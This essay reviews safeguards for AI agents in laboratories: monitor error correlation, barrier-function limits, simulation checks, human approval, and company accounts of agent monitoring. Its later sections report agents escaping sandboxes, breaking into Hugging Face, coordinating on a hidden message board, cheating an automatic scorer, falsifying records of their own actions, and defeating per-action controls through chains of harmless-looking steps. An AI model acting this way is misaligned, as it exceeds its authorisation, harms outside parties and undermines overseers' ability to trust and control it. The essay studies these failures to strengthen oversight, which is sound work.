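LABSHIELD gives a reason to be wary of a model's approval of a plan. Sun and colleagues had GPT-4o judge whether each plan was workable and safe, and separately whether it matched the experts' plan. GPT-4o's own plans scored 78.4% for being workable and safe but matched the experts' plans only 32.9% of the time. For GPT-5.2, the figures were 86.6% and 50.0%. Some gap is natural, because a plan can differ from the experts' and still be safe, but the gap for human participants was only three points. Sun and colleagues attribute much of the models' gap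 to a lenient judge.

Leniency is a particular danger when a model checks its own work. If it misunderstood the request when it wrote the protocol, it will probably misunderstand it again during the check. Choi and colleagues tried to reduce this risk in their Bradford assay by using a checker from a different company. This helps only to the extent that the two models make different mistakes.

### Blind spots that models share

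*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured this on multiple-choice questions by counting how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. If a question has three wrong options and the models choose among them independently and at random, they will agree a third of the time. Higher agreement suggests that their errors have a common cause.

The study found that models make correlated errors, and that the correlation is substantially higher between models from the same developer or with the same underlying architecture. Choosing a monitor from another company therefore has some benefit. But the correlation is also higher between more accurate models, even when they come from different developers, so a laboratory that pairs the two best models available may get less independence than it expects.

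Some of the agreement may arise because, according to the study, some wrong answers are closer to the truth than others, so even two good models may choose the same one. The reason hardly matters for a monitor, because the sample is still ruined if both models accept a wrong dilution that looks almost right.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) argues that such similarity weakens the use of one model to oversee another. A judge that would have made the same mistake is unlikely to flag it. The paper's measure of similarity is broader because it also includes agreement on correct answers and the probabilities that models assign to each option.

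Neither result gives a laboratory the correlation it needs to work out how many harmful actions two monitors will both miss. If monitors can only flag an action or let it pass, two that are both wrong about a harmful action always agree. The laboratory needs to know how often they are wrong on the same cases, and multiple-choice questions about general knowledge may be a poor guide to how often that happens with pipetting errors.

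Better models can make a safer pair of monitors even when their misses are more correlated. Suppose two mediocre monitors each miss 20% of harmful actions, with a correlation of 0.2 between their misses. Together they miss 7.2%. Two better monitors that each miss 5%, with a correlation of 0.6, together miss 3.1%. But the second monitor in the better pair catches only 38% of what the first misses, compared with 64% in the mediocre pair. A laboratory with excellent models might therefore gain more from spending on a different kind of check than on a second monitor.

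The laboratory tests also hint at shared weaknesses. In LabOPBench, questions about handling the product after a reaction were the worst category for seven of the eight models, which came from seven developers. In LABSHIELD, no model's list of hazard types overlapped with the experts' by more than about 31% on average, while people reached 87%. These results suggest that changing the supplier won't fix the problem. They don't prove that the models failed on the same individual cases, since two models can each get a third of the questions right without getting the same third right.

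Transparent glassware is probably the best example. If two models both fail to detect a clear liquid in a clear flask, adding a third is unlikely to help much, but a balance under the flask will still register the liquid's weight.

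## Engineering tests of limits that bind the agent

A monitor that misses three hazards in ten is less worrying if the agent can't carry out most dangerous actions. Engineers can build limits into the software and hardware between the agent and the instruments, so the monitor has fewer kinds of mistake to catch. Some of the designs published in 2026 are mainly proposals, while others have blocked an agent's requests on a working instrument.

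### Valid code and safe actions

A command can be valid code and still start a fire. "Heat to 150 °C" has the same form as "heat to 50 °C", but whether either is safe depends on what is in the flask. *Safe-SDL* (Zhang, Que and colleagues, 2026) calls this difference between valid and safe commands the "syntax-to-safety gap". It advises laboratories to assume that AI planners will always be unreliable and to enforce safety outside the planner.

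Their first layer is an operational design domain, a term from self-driving cars for the conditions in which a vehicle should be able to drive safely. In a laboratory, it becomes a list of conditions that a program can check. If x stands for the state of the laboratory, including its temperatures, pressures, robot positions and stocks, the agent may operate only where

c₁(x) ≤ 0, c₂(x) ≤ 0, and so on for every condition

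For a flask that must stay below 80 °C, c is the temperature minus 80. Other conditions can keep a robot arm out of an area, keep two chemicals apart, or require one step to come before another. The limits that owners declare in the Model Hardware Standard are simple conditions of this kind.

The mathematics doesn't help anyone decide which conditions to write. Zhang and colleagues list incidents in self-driving laboratories, such as overheated reactions, robot collisions and misidentified materials, and typically trace them to gaps in the domain, missing sensors or poor validation of the agent's procedures.

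A flask at 79 °C passes a check of its current temperature even if it is heating so fast that it will exceed the limit in seconds. A control barrier function deals with this by restricting how quickly the system may approach a limit.

### A heater near its limit

The barrier function, h, measures the remaining safety margin. It is positive inside the limit, zero at the limit and negative beyond it. In its simplest form, the barrier condition is

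dh/dt ≥ −γh

The left side is the rate at which the margin changes, and γ is a positive number that the engineer chooses. The margin can shrink no faster than γ times its current size. As the margin approaches zero, the rate at which it can shrink also approaches zero, so the system never crosses the limit.

For the flask, h is 80 − T, where T is the temperature. The margin shrinks as the flask warms, so the condition becomes

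dT/dt ≤ γ(80 − T)

Suppose that γ is 0.2 per minute and that full power heats the flask by 6 °C a minute. The flask loses 0.05 °C a minute for every degree it is above the room temperature of 20 °C. An agent trying to finish quickly requests full power the whole time.

| Temperature | Fastest permitted rise per minute | Rise per minute at full power | Power after the correction |
|---|---|---|---|
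| 50 °C | 6 °C | 4.5 °C | 100% |
| 60 °C | 4 °C | 4 °C | 100% |
| 70 °C | 2 °C | 3.5 °C | 75% |
| 78 °C | 0.4 °C | 3.1 °C | 55% |
| 80 °C | 0 °C | 3 °C | 50% |

A filter between the agent and the heater replaces each power setting the agent requests with the closest permitted one, so it changes nothing below 60 °C and then cuts the power gradually. Ten minutes after passing 60 °C, the flask is at about 77 °C, and it never goes above 80 °C.

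An ordinary thermostat would protect this flask about as well with much less effort. Barrier functions are more useful for systems that can't stop instantly, such as a moving robot arm, or that have to stay within several limits at once.

The guarantee also depends on assumptions that a laboratory can easily break. If the thermometer reads 3 °C low, the filter will hold the flask at 83 °C. If the software adjusts the power only every ten minutes, it will allow full power at 60 °C, and the flask will reach about 91 °C before the next adjustment. If the reaction produces its own heat and adds 5 °C a minute, the flask at 80 °C will keep warming by 2 °C a minute even with the heater off. No heater setting then satisfies the condition, so the laboratory needs active cooling or a limit on how much reagent goes in.

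Some processes are too fast for this kind of correction. Zhang and colleagues mention a heating technique that exceeds 3,000 kelvin within milliseconds. They recommend limiting the total energy available to such processes. They also want high-pressure vessels to have passive protection such as a rupture disk, which bursts at a set pressure even if all the software has failed.

The guarantee is an established result in control theory, which Zhang and colleagues apply to laboratories. They don't report measurements from a heater or any other device running their filter. In their most detailed example, the agent issues a command to inject all of a reaction's catalyst at once. A simulation predicts a spike to 300 °C, the software rejects the command, and the agent adds the catalyst in drops over 30 minutes instead. They present this as a documented intervention, but they don't name the reaction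 or give measured temperatures, so it is better read as an illustration. They also describe other groups' systems that contain parts of the design. They leave results from deployment to a later version of the paper, so nobody yet knows how many dangerous commands the complete design would stop.

### Rehearsing the run

The catalyst example depends on simulating an action before carrying it out. Zhang and colleagues propose a fixed sequence for every physical operation. The software logs the request, reserves the equipment, simulates the operation, checks the result against the limits, carries out the operation and confirms the outcome with sensors. Reserving the equipment prevents another agent from changing something between the simulation and the action. The software checks the whole simulated path because a reaction can start and finish at a safe temperature but overheat in between.

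*Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories* (Delley, Coller and colleagues, 2026) describes VERID, a system that a team at Google built and tried on a real liquid-handling robot. Like AutoDNA, VERID simulates the agent's code before any machine moves. Each simulation starts from a digital twin, a continuously updated record of where every plate is, how much liquid each well should hold and which pipette tips remain. The software repeats the check immediately before execution in case something has changed. In supervised runs, the operator's approval covers only the exact script that passed, so a rewritten program, like AutoDNA's after its heater conflict, would need approval again.

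The simulation caught a mistake that few people would have noticed in the code. The agent planned to lower eight pipette tips into a trough of dye at once, but the tips span at least 72.0 millimetres and the trough is 71.2 millimetres long. After the simulation rejected this plan, the agent decided to mix the dye with only seven of the tips.

The new plan passed the simulation but caused a different problem. Mixing coated the insides of the seven tips with concentrated dye, which later washed into the wells and added about 41% to the intended amount. The eighth tip delivered the right amount but looked faulty because its readings were 28% lower than the others'. The agent worked this out itself by repeating the test with the first tip dry instead of the eighth, which moved the low reading to the first tip. The simulation couldn't have predicted this because it tracks volumes and positions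 but not films of liquid on plastic.

It also missed a fault in a serial dilution, in which each well should contain half as much dye as the one before. Dense dye settled at the bottom of the wells, where the robot was pipetting, so each transfer carried over 68–70% of the dye instead of 50%. An error of this size would leave a sample about 25 times too concentrated after ten steps. The agent saw from the measurements that something was wrong and suspected poor mixing. A person found the full explanation by watching a side-view video, which also showed tips pressing against the bottom of the wells.

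That person could find the right moment in the video because VERID aligns its records to a single clock. For each run, it stores the state of the digital twin, camera footage, instrument readings and a line-by-line log of the program. A reviewer can start from a strange reading and look up which tip filled the well, at what height, and what the well looked like at the time. These records are much more useful than a log that shows only that the script finished.

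The records also let an agent resume after a fault. When a communication failure interrupted work on the fourth of four dyes, the agent continued from that point without redoing the first three. Resuming is safe only if the record matches the actual state of the bench, so a laboratory should confirm uncertain steps with a sensor before the agent continues.

In another test, the agent worked unsupervised, using camera images to identify mixtures of dyes. Its error score rose from 247 to 307 over four rounds because it kept adding concentrated dye that overloaded the camera. The simulation did not reject these experiments because they were all physically possible. The agent was limited to one plate and a set number of tips, which kept the waste small. It also wrote down what it had learned, and a second run using those notes reached an error score of 58 on another set of mixtures.

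Delley and colleagues don't report how many proposed runs the simulation rejected, how many of those rejections were mistaken or how many faulty runs it let through, so readers can't calculate its miss rate or false-alarm rate. The system is also meant to reject dangerous combinations of chemicals, but the experiments used only food dye and water, so they couldn't test that.

### Approving a campaign once

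The checks in Liu and colleagues' campaign are simpler. They compare each request with limits that a researcher approved at the start, rather than predicting what will happen. The agent drafts these limits from the researcher's description, and she sees them on one card. She can read the card properly in a minute or two, which is hardly possible with a script. But she can correct a wrong number in the draft more easily than she can notice that it leaves out a limit she would have wanted.

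The checks run on two computers. The agent's server checks the request against the approved limits, and a separate program on the computer that controls the instrument checks the method, the queue and whether someone else is using the instrument. If a bug in the server's check lets a bad request through, the program on the instrument's computer may still refuse it.

Of the 12 requests that these checks refused or deferred during the physical campaign, 11 were clumsy but not dangerous. Three repeated an identical call, three asked for a well that was already in the queue, and two tried to create a campaign that already existed. Three more came when the instrument was busy with another session or its queue was full. In the remaining request, the agent tried to start an injection before the researcher had given it permission to run the instrument. The software refused, and the agent posted the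 request in the project room for her to consider.

The physical campaign provided much less evidence about the limits that matter most. The agent never requested an unapproved method or exceeded its injection allowance, and the list of refusals includes no request for a forbidden well. The agent behaved well, so the campaign didn't show these checks stopping anything. A laboratory could test them in an afternoon by telling an agent to request one injection too many, a well outside the approved set and an unapproved method. It should also press the emergency stop, which has not been tested.

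The software enforces whatever number is in the campaign record. When the researcher raised the allowance outside the approval step, the checks applied the new limit. Anyone who can edit the record can change what the agent may do, so the record needs at least as much protection as the instrument.

A limit can also affect how well the agent works. Liu and colleagues replayed the experiment with stored data and gave the agent different injection allowances. With enough injections for all 28 wells, it went through the plate in order and reached the best well on its 21st injection. With smaller allowances, it typically reached that well on about its seventh. Only one replay used the full allowance, so the difference may be a coincidence, but a generous limit may encourage an agent to measure everything instead of thinking about what to measure next.

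None of these checks assesses chemical hazards, so Liu and colleagues suggest adding a separate chemical-safety agent to examine the experiment before a person approves the limits.

### Recognising a dangerous purpose

A pump's commands specify a volume and a flow rate. These can be the same whether the liquid will become a medicine or a poison, so a check on the commands can't detect a dangerous purpose. A simulation of the run has the same weakness.

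Reviewing a whole experiment may not reveal that it is part of a harmful project. Tang, Jin and colleagues (2024) warned in *Prioritizing Safeguarding Over Autonomy* that someone could ask an agent for several harmless components and later combine them into something harmful. A reviewer who sees only one of the requests may have no reason to object.

The proposed experiment is still the best thing to review, because it states what the customer wants to make and is much shorter than the list of commands. AutoDNA's long storage run, for example, began with a single request. A biologist could read that request, ask what the product is for and refuse the work before any machine starts. The access controls and records that Turner also wants can cover some of what such a review would miss.

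Access control limits who can submit a dangerous experiment, but it works badly if it relies on software to identify itself honestly. *Restricting AI Agent Use of Biological Tools* (Barkan, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), a study from the American research institute RAND, examined safeguards inside biological design tools that were meant to stop AI agents from helping non-experts. It found them ineffective against current agents, largely because several leading models concealed or misrepresented the fact that they were AI systems. A laboratory should therefore connect every request to a person whose identity it has checked itself. Liu and colleagues' system does part of this by attributing each action to a logged-in researcher, but someone else could steal the login, and it doesn't reveal the researcher's intentions.

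Another RAND study suggests that lack of expertise may become a weaker barrier. In *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) tested seven agents and found that they could perform initial interactions with biological tools. These interactions are far from designing a weapon, and the researchers call for separate tests of what agents can design.

Restricting tools may also become less effective. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, warns that agents may increasingly be able to approximate restricted tools using published literature and open-source software. An agent can't replace a physical laboratory this way, so checks at the laboratory should remain useful for longer. The Forum also expects cloud laboratories to reduce the expertise that advanced biology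 requires, which makes these laboratories' checks on customers more important.

Strict access rules hinder legitimate work, since most people who want to use a laboratory have good reasons. In Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026), Guerra of RAND proposes tiers of access for biological data, with the datasets most open to misuse reserved for legitimate scientists. A cloud laboratory could similarly accept routine protein assays from any verified customer but require institutional approval before work with pathogens.

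A laboratory that keeps each customer's order history can review a new request together with earlier ones, which helps when orders look harmless separately. Someone who splits the work between companies could still avoid notice unless the companies share information.

Software can do some of the screening. Zhang and colleagues propose lists of permitted materials and a block on controlled compounds. Both would still apply if someone tricked the agent into cooperating, but such lists can't detect a new hazard made from permitted ingredients. Delley and colleagues want to track what each sample contains and flag any protocol that makes DNA or RNA, so that a screening service can examine the sequence. Because a newly designed sequence may not resemble a known pathogen, they also want the screening to consider what the sequence does. They haven't built this part of their system.

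### Goals for people, execution for agents

Le Cong, a Stanford professor and co-founder of the laboratory AI system LabOS, told GEN, a biotechnology trade magazine, that a fully self-driving laboratory is a bad idea. He wants people to choose the objectives, set the constraints, judge the risks and interpret the results, while agents handle routine execution. He compares this to an autonomous car, in which the passenger chooses the destination and the car drives.

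Much of the evidence about human monitors shows that they lose concentration when watching routine work and approve many requests they should refuse. Asking a scientist to approve every transfer would therefore use up her attention on steps that a simulation or a fixed limit can check better. She is more likely to contribute something useful when she decides what the experiment should test.

The car comparison is less convincing as an argument about safety. Cong cites a crash rate 68% lower than that of human drivers, calculated from counts of crashes and miles driven, but laboratory agents have no comparable record. An experiment's goal can also be dangerous even if the agent carries it out perfectly, so Cong's division of labour needs someone to screen the goals people choose.

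Cong recommends adding an instruction to the agent's prompt: "Any actions not explicitly stated in the protocol need human approval." This is a sensible default, but it relies on the agent to recognise when it should ask. Software could enforce the rule more reliably by comparing each command with the approved script.

The rule would still stop the wrong actions in some cases. Suppose the protocol says to add all the catalyst at once, which is dangerous. That step needs no further approval because it is explicitly in the protocol, but moving a harmless sample to an identical heater does. If nobody is available to approve the move at night, the experiment could be delayed until morning. Tobias and Wahab's stricter requirement, that knowledgeable people approve every plan and all the code, would at least have a chemist review the catalyst step, though she might overlook it among hundreds of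 ordinary lines.

It would make more sense to base approval on a step's possible consequences. The laboratory could require separate approval for any step that might cause a fire, release something toxic or use up an irreplaceable sample, even if the step is in the protocol. The agent could make small changes within fixed limits without asking. This should produce few enough requests for a person to examine each one carefully, but somebody has to list the dangerous steps beforehand, and the list will always have gaps.

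Cong considers the risk of an AI system making and releasing a virus relatively low because it would need a human accomplice. This is reassuring about an agent acting alone, but the accomplice could help without knowing it. A technician in a cloud laboratory, for example, may load plates for customers she has never met. Cong also worries that people are connecting AI systems to important decisions without understanding the risks.

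A laboratory can also require frequent approvals at first and remove them as it gains experience. Zhang and colleagues suggest giving an agent more freedom after it completes enough operations without an incident, typically hundreds, and withdrawing that freedom automatically if something goes wrong. Three hundred clean runs would show with 95% confidence that fewer than about 1% of similar runs cause an incident. That may be fine for work with food dye, but it is far too weak for a reaction that could injure someone. The laboratory would also have to restart the count whenever it changed the model.

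## What AI companies report about monitoring their agents

AI companies probably run far more agents at once than any laboratory, mostly on software tasks. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic then found that its own models had entered real computer systems without permission during tests. That summer, both companies described how they monitor agents and what they were changing. Laboratories can learn from these accounts, but nearly all the evidence comes from the companies themselves.

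### Reading the whole session

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built to work on its own for very long periods. During limited internal use, the model did things that OpenAI's earlier tests had not revealed, so the company paused access.

Previous models usually stopped when they ran into a restriction, but this one often kept trying. OpenAI told it to post the results of one task only to Slack, a workplace chat service, but the task's public instructions asked participants to submit their results on GitHub, a code-sharing site. The model spent an hour finding a way out of its restricted environment and then submitted the results publicly. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other participants had already seen the method, and several later record entries cite it. OpenAI couldn't undo the disclosure, even though software mistakes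 are usually easier to undo than laboratory ones.

Many controls for AI assistants judge one action at a time, blocking forbidden actions and asking the user about sensitive ones. OpenAI found that its model could get around such controls through a series of steps that each looked acceptable. The company's new monitor follows everything the model does in a session and looks for signs that the model is bypassing a user's instruction or a safety limit. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who examines the work and decides whether to let the model continue.

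Reading the full history should help with requests like those that Hossain and colleagues' volunteers often approved, where the action was harmful only because of earlier steps. But the person who asked for the work and wants it finished makes the final decision. In Yan's experiment, people approved nearly half of the overreaching actions that a language model had referred to them. A laboratory might do better to send such alerts to a colleague with no stake in the result.

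OpenAI tested the monitor by replaying a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught "considerably more" of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low in severity. The company doesn't say how many replays it ran or what share of the harmful actions the safeguards caught. The model also didn't necessarily misbehave in the same way during the replays, which makes the result harder to interpret.

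In one of the missed cases, the model's commands kept hanging, so it tried to stop every process it had permission to stop on that machine. The command timed out before it took effect. A laboratory should rate such an action by the harm it could have caused, though OpenAI may be right that little was at risk in this case. If one computer controlled a heater, a shaker and an incubator, stopping every process could spoil several experiments at once.

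OpenAI reports no serious circumvention of the safeguards in the several weeks after it began restoring access. It made the first version of the monitor deliberately cautious and has since tuned it to interrupt less. Without false-alarm figures, outsiders can't tell how often the monitor interrupted legitimate work, or whether the tuning also led to more misses.

### From an alert to a pause

By August, OpenAI had a larger system with several stages, described in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token (the short piece of text a language model produces at each step). They pass suspicious cases to automated investigators, which use more computing power as a case escalates. The investigators read the agent's actions, its available reasoning and the full sequence of events, looking for unauthorised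 access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards.

The system needs several stages because the detectors make so many judgements. Suppose an agent produces a million tokens a day and a detector wrongly flags one in 100,000. Each agent would then cause ten false alarms a day, and a thousand agents would cause 10,000. Later stages can dismiss most of these without involving a person, but they can also dismiss real problems. If three stages each pass on 90% of real problems and their errors are independent, the system catches only 73%.

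OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring system flags a concern. If an agent has probably crossed a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. They then have 30 minutes to show conclusively that the alarm is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

This is a good rule because it makes stopping the default when people are unsure. An engineer paged at night can pause a run without first proving that something is wrong. OpenAI adds in its technical report on the Hugging Face incident that it is working on a way to end evaluations automatically if nobody answers the page. Song's qPCR arrangement at the University of Washington needs a similar rule.

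OpenAI requires monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of its commercial models, uses tools in an evaluation or in reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. For the more powerful Astra, the requirement covers all tool use. OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. A laboratory agent that spends most of its time waiting for instruments should take less computing power to monitor than one that writes code continuously, so computing power probably won't be the main obstacle to monitoring in a wet lab.

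### Blocking an action before it runs

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes the company's newest monitor for high-risk tests of its models. The monitor is a classifier, a program that sorts cases into categories. If a model aggressively probes the test environment, tries to escape it or unexpectedly gains internet access, the classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. A slow response from that person does little harm because the task has already stopped.

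Anthropic monitors most of its other internal agents offline, meaning it examines their work afterwards. It also runs its most autonomous agents in restricted environments or has classifiers check their actions. Changes to infrastructure code go through an automated review before they take effect.

Anthropic acknowledges that these efforts had largely missed evaluations, especially those run by outside partners. It had monitored some high-risk evaluations in real time but generally checked only a sample of transcripts afterwards. It began investigating past evaluations only after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, and it found three incidents. The earliest, from April, had gone unnoticed for about three months.

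Checking a sample is a reasonable way to measure a common problem but a poor way to find a rare one. Suppose a company checks one transcript in twenty, and three incidents each appear in a different transcript. Even a perfect reviewer would have about an 86% chance of missing all three. Similarly, a laboratory that audits every twentieth plate will learn a lot about routine pipetting errors but will probably miss a single plate where an agent did something dangerous.

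In its later assessment of the incidents, Anthropic says that its pre-release audits also gave no warning of misbehaviour this severe. It has since added tests that target the behaviour directly, including a hacking exercise with no permitted solution.

### When people dismiss the alarm

Anthropic's account also includes rare evidence of how its staff respond to automated alarms. The company trains its models on large numbers of artificial tasks, which it calls environments. If a model can earn a reward by cheating on a task, it may learn to cheat. Automated monitors flag suspicious environments, and a person decides whether each flag is correct.

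By spring 2026, Anthropic was producing training environments faster than it could vet them. In April it stopped all changes for about a month to rebuild the process. During the freeze, it flagged more than 10% of the environments in use for cheating, broken tasks or other faults, and brought them back only after fixing them. In some cases, human reviewers had wrongly dismissed flags as false alarms, so flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have.

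This resembles the overload in Bartolucci and Vivo's queueing model, in which growing congestion leads people to check less carefully. Anthropic doesn't say whether its reviewers were rushed, though, so they might have made the same mistakes even with more time. The company is tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag. A laboratory could similarly require reviewers to state what they checked, such as the volume in the well or the reading of a second sensor, before they clear an alarm.

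### The attack on Hugging Face

The Hugging Face incident is the most detailed public test of a company's oversight so far. OpenAI was using ExploitGym to measure how well models can exploit software weaknesses, and had turned off some of the usual safeguards to see what the models could do. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the AI evaluation organisation METR and a researcher from Redwood Research, reports that the experiments launched tens of thousands of agents.

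OpenAI intended the agents to work alone, but about 1,200 of them found a shared place to leave messages. Between the evening of 8 July and the end of 13 July, they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, an average of about nine a minute. About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. According to METR, they were mostly looking for information about the test's automatic scoring so that they could cheat to pass.

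Many of these agents had tasks that couldn't be solved. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of the company's models before the incident. These 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

The dates in OpenAI's technical report show how long people had to intervene:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
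|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using a message board and sees agents reach the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to an ExploitGym run, but on-call staff advise that it need not stop |
| 5 July | After an outage, a second alert leads OpenAI to take the affected service offline |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes the evaluations |
| 8 July | Agents regain internet access and set up a new message board |
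| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the break-in without knowing who was responsible |
| 19 July | A security alert flags unusual activity inside OpenAI |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the break-in and informs Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its involvement |

Hugging Face noticed and disclosed the attack before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. The alert on 19 July came from the agents' activity in OpenAI's own systems, which the company says played no part in the break-in. Without that activity, OpenAI might have taken longer to connect its agents to the attack.

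### What the monitoring missed

OpenAI already had monitors that read a model's chain of thought, the text in which it reasons before acting. They covered many training runs and most internal coding agents, but not these evaluations. OpenAI says its current system would have paged the security team more than a day before the break-in.

This is plausible because some agents wrote that they were probably exceeding their task. One noted that attacking an outside service was "arguably unauthorized" before continuing. But OpenAI used its knowledge of the incident to improve the monitor for its retrospective review, and recognising the same behaviour is probably easier than recognising something new. A fairer test would use a different kind of incident that the monitor's developers hadn't seen.

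Better detection alone might not have been enough. On 27 June, responders had already traced the suspicious activity to agents using an improvised message board, but the run continued. When the next alert came on 5 July, the leaders handling it did not understand why the message board mattered. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure both to notice warning signs and to act on them.

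OpenAI's new 30-minute rule could have changed the decision on 27 June if the alert had counted as severe. The responders knew that the agents' activity was real, so they couldn't have dismissed the alert as a false alarm. The company is also defining which behaviour staff must escalate, which teams must respond, and who may stop a run or allow it to resume. Passi and Singh recommend settling these questions in advance.

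OpenAI had left out other protections because it wanted to measure the models' full abilities. One was "auto-review", a mode available to its customers in which a second model checks requests for special permissions before they run. In preliminary tests, OpenAI found that this model would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each session it examined. Giving agents the standard instructions and software from OpenAI's coding product also reduced their tendency to attack outside systems to less than 1% of the original level.

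OpenAI began shutting down the active evaluations soon after investigating the alert of 19 July. By 23 July, staff had reported that all work with the model family mainly responsible had stopped, but on 29 July they found and shut down another version. An organisation therefore needs a complete list of its running agents as well as a way to stop them. OpenAI is building tools to halt evaluations across the company by type of agent, task or workload.

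### How much outsiders could check

METR and Redwood provided the main independent check. According to METR, three investigators spent six days at OpenAI, where they received about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free computing credits. If all three had done nothing but read for ten hours a day, they would have had about eight minutes for each extremely long transcript. They therefore relied heavily on AI agents to analyze the transcripts, though they describe these agents as often unreliable.

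The transcripts were also not entirely reliable, because in about 7% of them an agent had falsified part of the record of its own actions. The examples METR found were small and obvious tests, but it can't rule out that it missed better ones, and its automated search overlooked several cases that the investigators knew about. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a shorter account by the Redwood investigator, adds that the agents rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people and were instead trying to fool the automatic scorer. An automated monitor that trusted the same records could have been fooled too.

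The investigation did not test OpenAI's account of its own oversight. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked the investigators to look only at 7 to 13 July. METR gives a formal starting date of 26 June, but says nearly everything it reviewed came from 7 July or later. Its work therefore did not cover the warning signs in May or the alert of 19 July. It also did not assess how effective the safeguards and OpenAI's response were. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, although METR says the redactions left out nothing important to its conclusions except where it notes otherwise.

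OpenAI had outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, check its understanding of what the agents did (OpenAI, 2026). Their review makes the basic facts more credible but doesn't provide an error rate for the new monitors. Anthropic also plans to have METR review its incidents.

In its July and August posts, OpenAI doesn't report how many sessions the monitors paused, how many alarms were false or how many harmful actions got through. Anthropic explains what its classifier does after flagging an action, but doesn't report in the main text of its August post how often the classifier is right. A laboratory can copy these designs, but it can't estimate from the posts how many accidents the designs would prevent.

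Formal safety policies leave gaps as well. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* applies its risk assessments to models released outside the company. It applies them to internal models only "in some cases", for risks that come from circumventing oversight. Google DeepMind's policy, as quoted in *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025), has bodies such as its AGI Safety Council review and approve the response plan when alert thresholds are reached. Someone on duty still has to be able to stop an agent immediately, even if a council may be the right group to decide what happens to the model.

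### What would work in a wet lab

OpenAI and Anthropic both have an interest in laboratory agents, through the GPT-5 experiments at Ginkgo and the Model Hardware Standard. But the monitoring they describe covers computer systems, and none of their reported checks involve examining a physical sample. Some of the practices would work well in a wet lab, while others would need changes.

Blocking an action before it runs is even more valuable when the action uses up a sample. OpenAI's slower process can take up to 30 minutes for an alert and another 30 for a decision. That would be fast enough for a problem that develops over days, but far too slow for the overheating flask.

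Before copying OpenAI's rule of pausing when in doubt, a laboratory would have to decide what a safe pause means for each procedure, because physical processes continue after the software stops. It might mean cooling the flask for some reactions, or keeping the incubator running while blocking any new step for a cell culture.

Chain-of-thought monitoring should help to find an agent that knowingly exceeds its delegation limit or repeats an experiment until it gets a favorable result. It is less suited to honest mistakes, such as when GPT-5 made a unit error that left a plate with only sugars, or when Genentech's agent kept retrying in a foaming well. A monitor could still spot such mistakes in the reasoning, but it would have to check the arithmetic and understand the chemistry. It couldn't find an empty pipette tip that the agent itself hadn't detected.

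The value of reading an agent's reasoning also depends on how the developer trained the agent. Anthropic tries not to reward or penalise reasoning during training, because doing so could teach a model to hide what it is thinking. It found that a fraction of its training runs had accidentally rewarded or penalised the reasoning. A laboratory that buys access to a model has no practical way to check whether this happened, so it shouldn't rely on the reasoning alone.

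The falsified transcripts are another reason to keep evidence that the agent can't edit. A balance, a camera or a pressure sensor could send its readings directly to a separate computer.

Approval also has to come through a channel that agents can't write to. During the attack, one agent hesitated to run unauthorised code until another agent posted "GO" on the message board, which the first agent treated as authorisation. In a laboratory where agents plan, write code and schedule instruments for one another, as in AutoDNA, the software that controls the instruments should check for a decision from an identified person rather than accept a message reading "approved".

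Monitors also need to cover runs that people consider exceptions. OpenAI's monitors were not running on the evaluations that went wrong, and Anthropic had mostly checked only a sample of its own evaluations. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that filters meant to stop models from helping with biological weapons similarly did not run on contractors' conversations from May 2025 to April 2026. In a laboratory, the exceptions might be calibration runs, demonstrations and tests of a new agent, when staff are most likely to have switched a safeguard off.

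Anthropic now asks outside evaluators to confirm that a task is solvable before giving it to an agent, because agents given impossible tasks often look for ways around the rules. A research laboratory can't always do this, since there may be no way to know whether a compound can be made until someone has tried. The agent therefore needs an acceptable way to give up, such as reporting after ten failed attempts that the compound may be impossible to make, and the laboratory shouldn't score that report as a failure.

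Anthropic also suspects that its models kept believing they were in a simulation after seeing evidence that they had reached the real internet. Their instructions had wrongly said they had no internet access. The company now recommends telling a model "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access", because the instruction still applies if the model turns out to have access. Laboratory agents could be confused in the same way when they rehearse an experiment in software and then run it on real instruments. "Do not heat the flask above 80 °C" is safer than "The heater cannot exceed 80 °C", and the instrument's own limit should hold even if the agent thinks the experiment is simulated.
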